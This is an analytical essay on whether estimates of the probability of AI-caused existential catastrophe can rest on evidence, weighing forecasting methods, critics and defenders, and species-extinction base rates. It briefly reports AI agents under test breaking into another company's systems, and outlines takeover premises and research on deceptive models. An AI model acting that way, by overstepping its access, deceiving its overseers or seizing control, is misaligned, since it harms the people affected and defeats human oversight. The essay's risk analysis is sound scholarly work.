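# Can the probability of a technological catastrophe be grounded in evidence?

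## What a doom probability says and what could ground it

People who build or study artificial intelligence often give a percentage for how likely they think the technology is to destroy humanity or permanently strip it of control over its future. They call this number p(doom), short for "probability of doom". L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Canada, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with spreading it. In September 2026, the Financial Times columnist Tim Harford described p(doom) as "suddenly mainstream".

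A quarrel began on September 8, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), publicly backed him. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, in a post quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The figure was his own, not the company's, and he later called the risk from today's models low, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted.

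The BBC programme Newsnight then put Hubinger's figure to Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports his answer that 10% seemed to him "not an unreasonable estimate", that it would be "very foolish" to assume 1%, and that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Two weeks later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast that the 10% was "not grounded on science" (Herb Scribner, *Enough predictions*, 2026).

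Neither Hinton nor Huang thinks the number comes from a calculation, but they disagree about whether it is worth stating. Hinton told CNN in August that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess". In October he answered Huang directly, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his Guardian interview. He said he was not predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious could really happen. He added that a person who hears that a car has a 10% chance of overturning does not get into it.

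### Event, date and condition

We need to know what a probability refers to before we can ask what supports it. Hubinger's post was fairly clear about this, but news coverage still altered the claim. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) uses "within the next decade" in its text but "this decade" in its summary, which shortens the period from ten years to about four. Leanne Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger had not stated. L'Express credited the 10% to Coxon rather than Hubinger.

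The worst source of confusion is that people mean different events by "doom". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, means "literally everyone on the planet dying", as quoted in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is well known for his 25% estimate, but Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* reports it as the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could cover much besides extinction. Hinton's usual range of 10–20% is given as the chance of extinction in the Chinese report and as the chance of societal collapse in Scribner's account of Huang's interview.

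P(doom) usually means someone's probability that AI will cause an *existential catastrophe*, the standard term for human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People often give this probability without a date or an exact definition of the event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides existential catastrophe into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on, even prosperously, but have lost any realistic way of regaining influence over the long-term future. These outcomes overlap but are not equivalent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates all of them from a *catastrophic* risk, which affects roughly 10% of the world's population and leaves recovery possible. The gravest case in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a forecasting project that Harford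 describes, is also the loss of 10% of the world's population, which would mean more than 800 million deaths but not extinction.

Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, and it also involves the death of at least 10% of people. For the same date and the same condition, the probability of extinction therefore can't be higher than the probability of either of the other two events. Either of those two could be more probable than the other, because each can happen alone. A plague could kill a billion people and leave civilization able to recover, and a peaceful but permanent loss of control could kill nobody.

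Dates matter nearly as much. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10–20% within three decades, according to Okezone's *Ilmuwan Penerima Nobel Beri Peringatan* (2024). The question he faced on Newsnight covered a single decade, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). The two answers sound alike but imply different levels of risk. If the risk were the same every year, 10–20% over thirty years would be between 3.5% and 7% per decade, while 10% per decade would be 27% over thirty years. Most worried researchers don't expect a constant risk, since they tie it to the arrival of particular systems, but the calculation shows how far the date can move the number. Huang has put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0%, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*, which cites CBS. His estimate is logically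 compatible with Hubinger's, which covers the decade to 2036, because the risk could fall after 2030.

Speakers most often leave out the condition on which the probability depends. A probability may assume that present policy continues, or that nobody makes any further effort at safety, or it may be a plain forecast that allows for whatever companies and governments are likely to do. Two researchers who share every belief on the subject can therefore give different answers, and a newspaper could present them as opponents. Suppose both think that existential catastrophe by 2100 has a probability of 10% if present policy continues and 40% if nobody does any further safety work, and that half of these catastrophes would be extinctions. The first takes a question about p(doom) to mean extinction under present policy, and answers 5%. The second takes it to mean any existential catastrophe if nobody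 does further safety work, and answers 40%. Neither answer is a forecast, which would also need the probability of each policy. If both researchers think there is an 80% chance that present policy continues and a 20% chance that safety work stops, their shared forecast of existential catastrophe is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%, or 16%.

Some of the spread in these numbers, from 0% to 99.99%, must therefore come from people answering different questions. That can't explain all of it, because Soares and Huang would still disagree if the event, date and condition were fully specified.

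### What kind of probability it is

The word "probability" has several meanings, and only some of them can apply to a p(doom). A *frequency* is the share of cases in which something happened, such as coin tosses that came up heads. A *physical chance* is a property of a system that produces such frequencies. For example, about half the atoms in a radioactive sample decay within its half-life, regardless of what anyone believes, and physicists can check this by counting. A *credence*, or subjective probability, is a person's degree of belief. Someone who gives a 50% chance that tomorrow's meeting will be a waste of time is reporting their confidence, given what they know about the agenda and the guests.

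A p(doom) is at most a credence, meaning someone's degree of belief. It is not a frequency, since nobody has a record of how civilizations that built superhuman machines fared. The world in its present state may have a definite physical chance of ending in catastrophe, much as an atom has a definite chance of decaying. But no theory exists from which to calculate that chance, no one can run the system twice, and its parts include governments that may change course on hearing the estimate. A p(doom) can therefore only express a belief about the chance. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay hostile to p(doom) estimates, also concludes that every p(doom) anyone hears is a credence, which is consistent with Hinton's talk of gut feeling.

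To be coherent, credences must add up to one across all the possible outcomes, and the credence in extinction cannot exceed the credence in a wider event that includes it. But one person can put existential catastrophe at 2% and another at 95% without either breaking these rules. For a credence to inform other people about the world, it needs support beyond the speaker's own judgment.

Forecasters usually support a probability by assigning the new case to a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases, and using the *base rate*, which is how often the outcome occurred in that class. Insurers price a young man's car policy this way. Hinton did something similar in his 2024 interview when he asked how many examples people knew of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one. The only example he could think of was a baby controlling its mother, which evolution allows.

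But every event belongs to many classes. Extinction through AI might count as a new technology going wrong, a disaster for a species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and each description points to a different rate. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this *reference class problem* affects every interpretation of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. To form a reasonable belief about a single event, a person still has to decide what sort of event it is.

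The forecaster's track record is a second kind of support. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who has said 17% several hundred times is well calibrated at that level if roughly 17% of those events happened. Calibration describes the whole set of forecasts, so it cannot show that any single one was right. Measuring it also requires knowing whether the events happened. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for measuring the accuracy of experts, has forecasters define the event and set a deadline, then waits for the outcome. Harford notes that waiting is not fully satisfactory when the event is the death of everyone.

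Some would say that at this point there is no longer a probability. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where one can calculate the odds, as at a roulette wheel, from *uncertainty*, where nobody understands the situation well enough to do so. He thought the two differed in kind. Followers of Thomas Bayes, whose eighteenth-century theorem governs how credences should change, reply that a person can always express a degree of belief by naming a number or choosing between bets, so Knight's uncertainty is only a credence with little evidence behind it. On Knight's view, a figure such as 10% presents an uncertainty as if it were a risk. Bayesians consider the figure a legitimate starting point and think what matters is how it changes when evidence arrives.

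### How evidence moves a credence

Bayes' theorem is easiest to use in odds. Odds compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior* odds are those a person held before an observation, and the *posterior* odds are those they should hold after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. If the prior odds of catastrophe are 1 to 9, and an observation is three times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, the posterior odds are 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%.

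The difficulty is in justifying the likelihood ratio of 3. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hinton says the episode would have been fantasy a few years earlier. Someone who thinks such a break-in is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe should raise their probability of catastrophe from 10% to 25%. Someone else may think that companies would have early accidents like this, and learn from them, in either world. For that person the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%. Both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly, but the theorem doesn't determine which ratio is right.

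Prior odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by, so no observation could change the estimate of someone who really holds a probability of 0%. The same is true of 100%. Huang's 0% by 2030 is best read charitably, as a very small probability rounded down.

### Three tests

Huang complained that Hinton's figure is not grounded, and that word needs a definition before anyone can judge the complaint. A grounded estimate is one that passes three tests:

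- Data constrain it, so that many values are out of the question.
- New data could correct it.
- People who start from different but reasonable opinions converge on it once they have seen the data.

A mortality table is the clearest example. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out how long people in the city could expect to live. He found that about 36 of every 100 children born there died before their sixth birthday. His methods were crude, but he could not have published 72 instead of 36 without contradicting burials that other people could count. Anyone could also repeat his calculation with each new year's deaths and check whether he was wrong.

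Suppose one of Graunt's readers first guessed that 10% of children die so young and another guessed 60%, each as firmly as if the guess rested on 100 children they had known. Both then see the records of 10,000 children, 3,600 of whom died that young. Adding the records to the original guess gives the first reader 3,610 out of 10,100, or 35.7%, and the second 3,660 out of 10,100, or 36.2%. The records narrow the gap between their estimates from 50 percentage points to half a point.

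Graunt's figure is limited, though, because it describes London's children as a group. A parent asking about one particular child would have had to decide whether to use the rate for the whole city, for a rich parish or for a plague year, which is Hájek's problem again. But the parent could at least choose among several classes that had records.

Credences about a single event can also converge if the evidence is plentiful and people agree on what it means. Suppose two people start at 10% and 1%, and both accept a likelihood ratio of 3 for each observation. After one observation they are at 25% and about 3%, still far apart, but after ten independent observations both are above 99%. Whether estimates of p(doom) can converge this way depends on whether enough such observations exist and whether people who disagree about the danger would accept the same ratios.

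People who defend estimating the probability of a technological catastrophe cite how humans have treated other species, the record of earlier technologies, models that break the risk into steps, surveys, forecasts by people with a proven record, and experiments on AI systems. Each kind of evidence has to be judged on all three tests separately, because it can pass one and fail another. A survey, for example, can be repeatable and still measure only what people believe.

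## The charge that the numbers are unfalsifiable stipulations

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody who gives a p(doom), a probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, can offer a skeptic a good reason to accept it. More than two years later they republished the essay with a new preface, in which they say that current estimates are no more rigorous. Their complaint is specific to this probability. They think that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and Narayanan advises a panel of AI experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. They also don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

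### Three ways to persuade a skeptic

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a skeptic: induction (reasoning from past cases), deduction (reasoning from a theory of how the event would come about), and personal judgment.

Induction needs a reference class, and choosing one always takes some intuition. The choice does little harm in car insurance, where the estimate might move by 20% depending on which past drivers the insurer uses. It is harder in politics. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have treated the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Tetlock, who gave this example, thinks such comparisons are still useful. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction through AI is much less like any past event than a Greek exit was. People have proposed animal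 extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is relevant to whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

Deducing a probability requires a theory. In *The Adventure of the Six Napoleons*, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them, and only the choice of bust is left to chance. Astronomers can do something similar with asteroids, whose behavior follows known physics. Nobody has such a theory for AI. Some researchers have tried to calculate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a human brain, and then assuming a figure for the brain. Even if both assumptions were right,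 the answer would have no bearing on whether people would lose control of the machine.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that offering a judgment without past cases or a theory only hides the need for one or the other. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients may sense that one is seriously ill without being able to say why, but no forecaster has seen an AI catastrophe. They also argue that a good record on other questions doesn't help much, because skill at forecasting elections may not carry over and the usual ways of scoring forecasts barely penalize exaggerated estimates of very rare events.

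A *stipulated parameter* is an input that someone chooses by judgment because no available data determine it. Most risk estimates contain a few. Even a forecaster with a good model has to allow for the chance that the model is wrong, which the model can't calculate. For asteroids, this allowance adjusts an existing calculation, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no such calculation exists for AI, and the whole estimate is a stipulation.

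But they move too quickly from weak evidence to no evidence. They accept that a reference class can be more or less suitable, yet they conclude that we can learn nothing about the main uncertainties from the proposed comparisons. Evidence can be too weak to establish one number but strong enough to rule out others. Before the search begins, for example, Holmes has no idea which bust holds the jewel, but he would be wrong to give any one of them a 90% chance.

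### Outcomes that depend on future knowledge

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better evidence could emerge, though they don't expect it to. An older argument implies that waiting for such evidence is pointless. The philosopher Karl Popper made this argument about history, and the physicist David Deutsch applies it to probabilities.

Popper was attacking theories like that of Marx, who claimed to have found the laws by which societies develop. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) sets out his reasoning in five steps. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history. We can't predict by scientific methods how our knowledge will grow, because we can't know today what we will only find out tomorrow. So we can't predict the course of history. This means there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics. The search for history's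 laws therefore fails. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to bring mass starvation. Malthus reasoned from the best knowledge of his day and could not have foreseen how much more food later farmers would learn to grow.

Deutsch makes the same point about energy in an interview with Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*. A person forecasting the world's energy supply in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and nobody knew that it could produce energy. Deutsch adds that even a forecaster who somehow knew about nuclear power might have wrongly concluded that people would burn much less fossil fuel and that the planet would not warm. The forecaster could not have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear energy.

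Deutsch calls a forecast a *prediction* if a good explanation backs it and a *prophecy* if none does. Walker asked him about the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Deutsch said that people should "absolutely not" use such figures to decide which dangers to address first. He made an exception for cases such as asteroids from the asteroid belt, where an explanation supplies the probability. In a talk that *David Deutsch on How to Think About the Future* summarizes, he called any use of probability invalid for outcomes that depend on new ideas.

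This last claim is too strong. We can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the ideas that will lead to it. An amateur playing Garry Kasparov can expect to lose without knowing which moves Kasparov will make. Deutsch could answer that we have a good explanation in this case, since we know how much better Kasparov plays. But then the test is whether a good explanation exists, and new ideas alone don't rule out a probability. Many people who fear AI think they have such an explanation. They argue that a system much better than humans at planning would defeat us for the same reason that Kasparov defeats amateurs. The comparison is open to doubt, since chess has fixed rules and a long record of games, and nobody can infer from chess what an AI would want. But critics have to answer it on those grounds, and can't dismiss it just because the future will contain discoveries.

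As McDonough notes, Popper accepted that his argument allows some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions. A conditional claim about AI might qualify if someone could state the conditions precisely enough.

The unpredictability of future knowledge also gives no reason to prefer a low number, since future researchers may find ways to control powerful AI and ways to make it more dangerous. Deutsch believes that prophecies lean towards pessimism, understandably, because people can list today's problems but not future solutions. But they can't list future problems either, so if his argument invalidates Hubinger's 10%, it also invalidates Huang's 0%.

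The economist John Maynard Keynes used examples rather than a theory of knowledge to separate what people can calculate from what they can't. In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), he called the length of a human life only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. He wrote that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, when a new invention would become obsolete, or the position of wealthy people in 1970.

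Forecasters have since made some progress with the first item on Keynes's list. In December 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus asked its users whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their combined estimate was 34% by December 15 and jumped to 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. One good forecast proves little, but people now make enough short-range forecasts about war that anyone can check how often they come true. Keynes's other examples lie decades ahead or depend on new technology, and a p(doom) is more like those.

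Keynes said that the need to act still forces people to behave as if they had a proper calculation behind them. One way they do this is to distrust their own judgment and copy the average opinion. He thought this opinion was liable to collapse suddenly because so little supports it. Someone who adopts a p(doom) of 10% because respected people say 10% is in the same position.

### Whether an outcome could refute the number

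Critics who call a p(doom) unfalsifiable may mean that no outcome could refute it, that nothing supports it, or that it shouldn't be the basis for policy. These charges are independent. Astronomers have good support for their estimates of the chance of a large asteroid impact this century, although neither an impact nor a century without one would refute them. A pollster may have excellent grounds for giving a candidate a 90% chance of winning, but that doesn't entitle the government to cancel the vote.

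Cosmos Institute uses an example to argue that no outcome can refute a p(doom) estimate. If someone's p(doom) is 30% and all goes well, they can point to the other 70%. If catastrophe comes, they can say they had warned it might. This is true of every probability strictly between 0 and 1 for a one-time event, including a forecast that a candidate has a 30% chance of winning an election. If the objection were decisive, it would also rule out all forecasts of single elections.

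The critics answer that people can check an election forecaster's calibration. Suppose a forecaster has said 30% on a hundred separate occasions and the event happened on 60 of them. If the forecasts had been right and the events independent, the chance of it happening that often would be less than one in a billion. People could conclude that the forecaster was bad without knowing which of the forecasts were. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a group of forecasters who favored incumbents would be caught this way after a few elections. There is no such set of cases for checking forecasts of humanity's destruction.

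Both sides agree on more of this than the heat of the dispute suggests. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote the best-known defense of probabilities for unique events, Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that they largely agree with it. Alexander's example is Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, giving a 17% chance that Joe Biden would be impeached. Joe Biden's presidency happened once, but Alexander thinks the 17% has special properties:

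- The team's forecasts at that level are well calibrated.
- Other good forecasters, working on their own, arrive at similar figures.
- The figure goes up and down with the news, by amounts that most people find reasonable.
- An oil trader who relied on such figures would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random.

If critics insist that 17% is not a real probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and carry on using it.

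No one can show that Hubinger's 10% has any of these properties. There are no past AI catastrophes to check it against. Informed people give very different figures, and they disagree about how much an event such as the July break-in at Hugging Face should change them. Alexander concedes that people hold probabilities about AI less firmly than probabilities about impeachment, but he argues that using words instead is worse. A space agency might act differently on a 5% chance and a 25% chance of reaching Mars by 2050, and an expert who calls both "unlikely" withholds useful information. He also does not think that giving a precise figure implies great knowledge. He would give a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin, and also for a coin that he knows is biased without knowing which way.

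That defends the 10% well as a report of what Hubinger believes, but it gives other people no reason to believe the same. Even as a report, the number can mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would call someone a techno-optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times smaller. Cosmos Institute objects to "shmrobability" because people treat the number as a rough shorthand when someone questions it, but then multiply it by the value of humanity's future as though it were a measurement.

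A single outcome can also teach us something. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 95% and another puts it at 1%. The first gives survival a 5% chance and the second gives it 99%, so if humanity survives, that outcome favors the second estimate by about 20 to 1. If the two estimates were 10% and 1%, survival would favor the lower one by only 1.1 to 1. The charge that nothing could count against a p(doom) is therefore weakest against the most extreme pessimists, provided they name a date, and strongest against middling figures such as Hubinger's.

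People also don't have to wait until 2100 to test these numbers. Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2024 that forecasters can compare their views on events that would come well before any catastrophe. She imagines one person whose p(doom) is one in a million and another whose p(doom) is 10%. The first puts the chance that a cyberattack using AI will shut down the American power grid for a day at 1%, and the second puts it at 80%. If the attack happens, the first person should raise their p(doom) steeply, while the second should barely change theirs.

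In Hickman's example, the first person's p(doom) rises from one in a million to one in a thousand after the attack. This must be a slip, because Hickman calls the rise tenfold and because the new figure contradicts the person's other estimates. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after it is one in 100,000, already ten times the person's original p(doom). The slip helps Hickman's case, since nobody could have spotted it if the imaginary forecaster had stated only the one-in-a-million figure.

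The power cut would be strong evidence about who understands cyberattacks, but it would be evidence about who is right on extinction only if both of a person's estimates came from the same understanding of AI. Cosmos Institute sees this gap between the two estimates as the main difficulty and illustrates it with Covid. If an epidemiologist in early 2020 had said that the virus killed 10% of the people it infected, when the true figure was nearer 1%, hospital data would soon have exposed the error. Epidemiologists had models that connected admissions to deaths, and they could test them against later deaths. AI researchers can likewise test whether a certain kind of training makes a model deceptive, or whether bad behavior in one task spreads to others. But they have no model that turns such results into a probability of extinction. Someone who decides that the danger comes from competition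 for resources rather than from deceptive systems can raise their estimate from 5% to 7.5%, and no observation counts against the change.

No outcome could refute a p(doom), but the same is true of a probability forecast for a single election. The difference is that the election forecast comes from a method that people have tested on other elections. The charge against p(doom) is therefore sound only if it means that too little supports the number.

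### Ignorance and safety

Even if nothing supports any particular number, it would be a mistake to conclude that the danger is small. People sometimes do, and the economist Tyler Cowen came close in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He argued that nobody at the start of printing knew what it would lead to, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. He thought that people who discuss the subject at length talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easy to describe destruction and hard to imagine how a very different world would work. He concluded that "we should take the plunge", though he supported AI safety work and had funded some.

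Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He gives the example of astronomers seeing a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would know nothing about its purpose, and nobody would find that reassuring.

Alexander considers three ways of making Cowen's argument work and rejects them all. The first is that humanity's long survival means the risk is low until someone proves otherwise. But the starship has no base rate, and for AI the choice of comparison can produce almost any rate. Major inventions have never wiped out humanity, while more intelligent human species, on Alexander's telling, replaced their predecessors every time. The second is that extinction is one possibility among a hundred and so has a 1% chance. On that reasoning, thinking up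 more possibilities would lower the risk. The third is that a danger should be given zero probability until someone proves it. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus passing between humans. The virus did spread that way, but nobody had yet studied the question.

These replies defeat the argument that Alexander attributes to Cowen, but Alexander leaves out part of what Cowen wrote. Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because Americans have lived through unusually calm decades that are ending whatever anyone does about AI. He sees a choice between two uncertain futures, and thinks the one with AI at least brings large benefits.

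This argument is better than the fallacy, but it depends on forecasts. Cowen expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, sees no prospect of international cooperation, and thinks that waiting could let China shape the technology. If nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of a radical technology, these claims are as doubtful as the pessimists'. Even if standing still is impossible, going more slowly might be safer.

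A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* points out that real agnosticism should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. But agnosticism alone doesn't determine what probability they should settle on. Alexander proposes 50%, which he thinks is the right probability for any statement we know nothing about. The hosts of *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast episode about his essay, call this reasoning insane. The rule also gives inconsistent probabilities when there are three possible outcomes. Suppose we know nothing about whether AI will cause extinction, permanent disempowerment without extinction, or neither. Giving each 50% makes a total of 150%. Giving each a third avoids that, but then the answer depends on how finely we divide the possibilities, which is Alexander's own objection to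 counting scenarios.

Alexander adds that everyone knows something about AI. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, which is a reason for a low number, and AI seems more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts, which is a reason for a higher one. These points are sensible, but Alexander gave a 33% chance of human extinction from AI in his reply to Cowen, and he doesn't show in either essay how such considerations lead to 33% rather than 3%.

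### The burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate objection to using these numbers in law. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a reason, unlike someone offering odds on the Kentucky Derby, whose offer people can decline. They cite the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and run. Such a ban would seriously burden some companies and researchers, and the government could not adequately explain it by saying that experts put the risk at 10% if the experts couldn't explain that figure. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts in academic work or in a company's private decisions.

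This is a good objection to the number, but some reasons for a restriction don't depend on it. Cosmos Institute observes that governments fund preparations for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one. A government might likewise justify a rule about testing AI agents by pointing to the break-in at Hugging Face, which people can examine whatever their p(doom). *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* describes a general method of this kind, in which people propose actions, criticize them and choose the one that survives best. They would still have to decide how much weight to give the criticism that an action might kill everyone, which is hard without some idea of how likely that is.

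Lawmakers could not learn from even a well-founded p(doom) how much a measure would change the risk, and policy depends on that change, as a reader commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. A law that lowers a 10% risk to 9.9% removes a tenth of a percentage point, while a law that halves a 1% risk removes half a point, five times as much. The reader adds that for AI it is hard to say what the risk would be without any safety measures, because companies work on controlling their systems to have a product to sell.

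Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Another reader asked how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They promised to defend the claim in a later essay. In this one, they say only that the burden of proof falls on high estimates, because people are using those to argue for limits on freedom. They would examine low estimates just as closely if, "in some strange future world", anyone used them to justify restrictions.

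Each camp tries to place the burden of proof on the other. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, one side sees no reason to be more than 90% confident that AI will advance at a survivable pace, and a critic replies, "You only appeal to uncertainty." A reader of Astral Codex Ten called this "null hypothesis football", because each team treats its own assumption, either risk or no risk, as the default until someone proves otherwise.

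Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because coercion needs a justification. But people who think a company may be endangering their lives can also object that nobody asked for their consent. Governments already assign the burden differently for different products. A company must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, but it can usually sell a new kind of chair without doing so. Treating AI like a chair would give the state a reason to hold back until someone produces better evidence, but it would not be evidence that the risk is low or that restrictions would make the danger worse.

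## Human treatment of other species as a reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss animal extinction, among other comparisons, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Two of the best-known scientists who worry about AI take it much more seriously. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, describes what he calls the *gorilla problem* in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans. Humans became much more intelligent, and gorillas now survive only where people leave them enough forest. Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and independence in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

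Hinton makes the same point when he asks how often a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one and can think only of a baby and its mother. Voters also remove ministers who are cleverer than they are, and shareholders dismiss brilliant engineers. But these gaps in intelligence are tiny compared with the one between a person and a gorilla, and laws and greater numbers make up for them. Germs are a harder case. Smallpox, which has no intelligence, killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, so a species can do terrible harm to a cleverer one. People then worked out how to eradicate it, which fits Hinton's claim about who ends up in control.

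To carry the argument over to AI, a person has to accept four premises:

1. Humans came to dominate other species because of their intelligence.
2. Someone will build AI systems that surpass humans by a comparable margin.
3. Those systems will pursue goals that conflict with what people need.
4. People will fail to prevent this or to reverse it, although they built the systems.

The case of gorillas is evidence for the first premise and for what might happen if all four are true, but it is not evidence about whether the second is true.

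Even the first premise, that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, is uncertain. Our species is about 300,000 years old and was fairly rare for most of that time, with much the same brain as today. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), attributes our dominance mainly to culture, meaning knowledge that builds up over generations and that no individual could work out alone. He describes well-equipped European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived comfortably for centuries. If Henrich is right, we should not expect a lone machine to take over the world through intelligence alone. But this gives limited reassurance, because AI systems learn from a large part of everything people have written, and developers can copy what one system has learned into thousands of others.

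### Extinction rates

Russell's argument doesn't include a probability. The natural way to estimate one is to treat species that have lived alongside humans as a reference class and count how many died out.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, the main register of how close species are to extinction. By late 2025 it covered just over 170,000 species. Roughly 900 of them, or about 0.5%, have died out since 1500. About 85 of the 6,000 mammal species have died out, or 1.4%. People caused most of these losses by hunting, clearing land and introducing animals such as rats and cats to islands.

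The 0.5% figure is probably too low. Biologists have assessed most birds and mammals but only a small fraction of invertebrates, and the IUCN counts a species as extinct only after thorough searches have failed to find it. In *The Sixth Mass Extinction* (2022), Robert Cowie, Philippe Bouchet and Benoît Fontaine extrapolated from land snail losses to estimate that 7.5–13% of all known species have disappeared since 1500, at least fourteen times the Red List's rate over the same period.

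Very large animals fared far worse over a longer period. *The Late-Quaternary Megafauna Extinctions* (Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues, 2024) reports that 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more were alive 50,000 years ago. Only 11 remain, including the elephants and hippos, a loss of 81%. Scientists still dispute how much the changing climate contributed, but Svenning and colleagues hold humans mainly responsible.

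At least four other kinds of human were alive within the past 100,000 years: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans, and two small island species called *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis*. All of them are now extinct. The other great apes have survived so far, but the IUCN classes all seven species of gorilla, chimpanzee, bonobo and orangutan as endangered or critically endangered.

Domesticated animals also belong in the table, because people found them useful. Jared Diamond counted fourteen species of large plant-eating mammal that people domesticated before the twentieth century, including cattle, horses and llamas, and all fourteen still exist.

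| Reference class | Extinct | Base rate if doom means extinction | Base rate if doom means loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| All species on the Red List, since 1500 | about 900 of 170,000 | 0.5% | unknown; about 28% are threatened |
| Mammals, since 1500 | about 85 of 6,000 | 1.4% | unknown; about a quarter are threatened |
| Great apes other than humans, past 50,000 years | 0 of 7 | 0% | 100% |
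| Large domesticated mammals | 0 of 14 | 0% | 100% |
| Plant-eating land mammals of a tonne or more, past 50,000 years | 46 of 57 | 81% | 100% |
| Other human species, past 100,000 years | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% |

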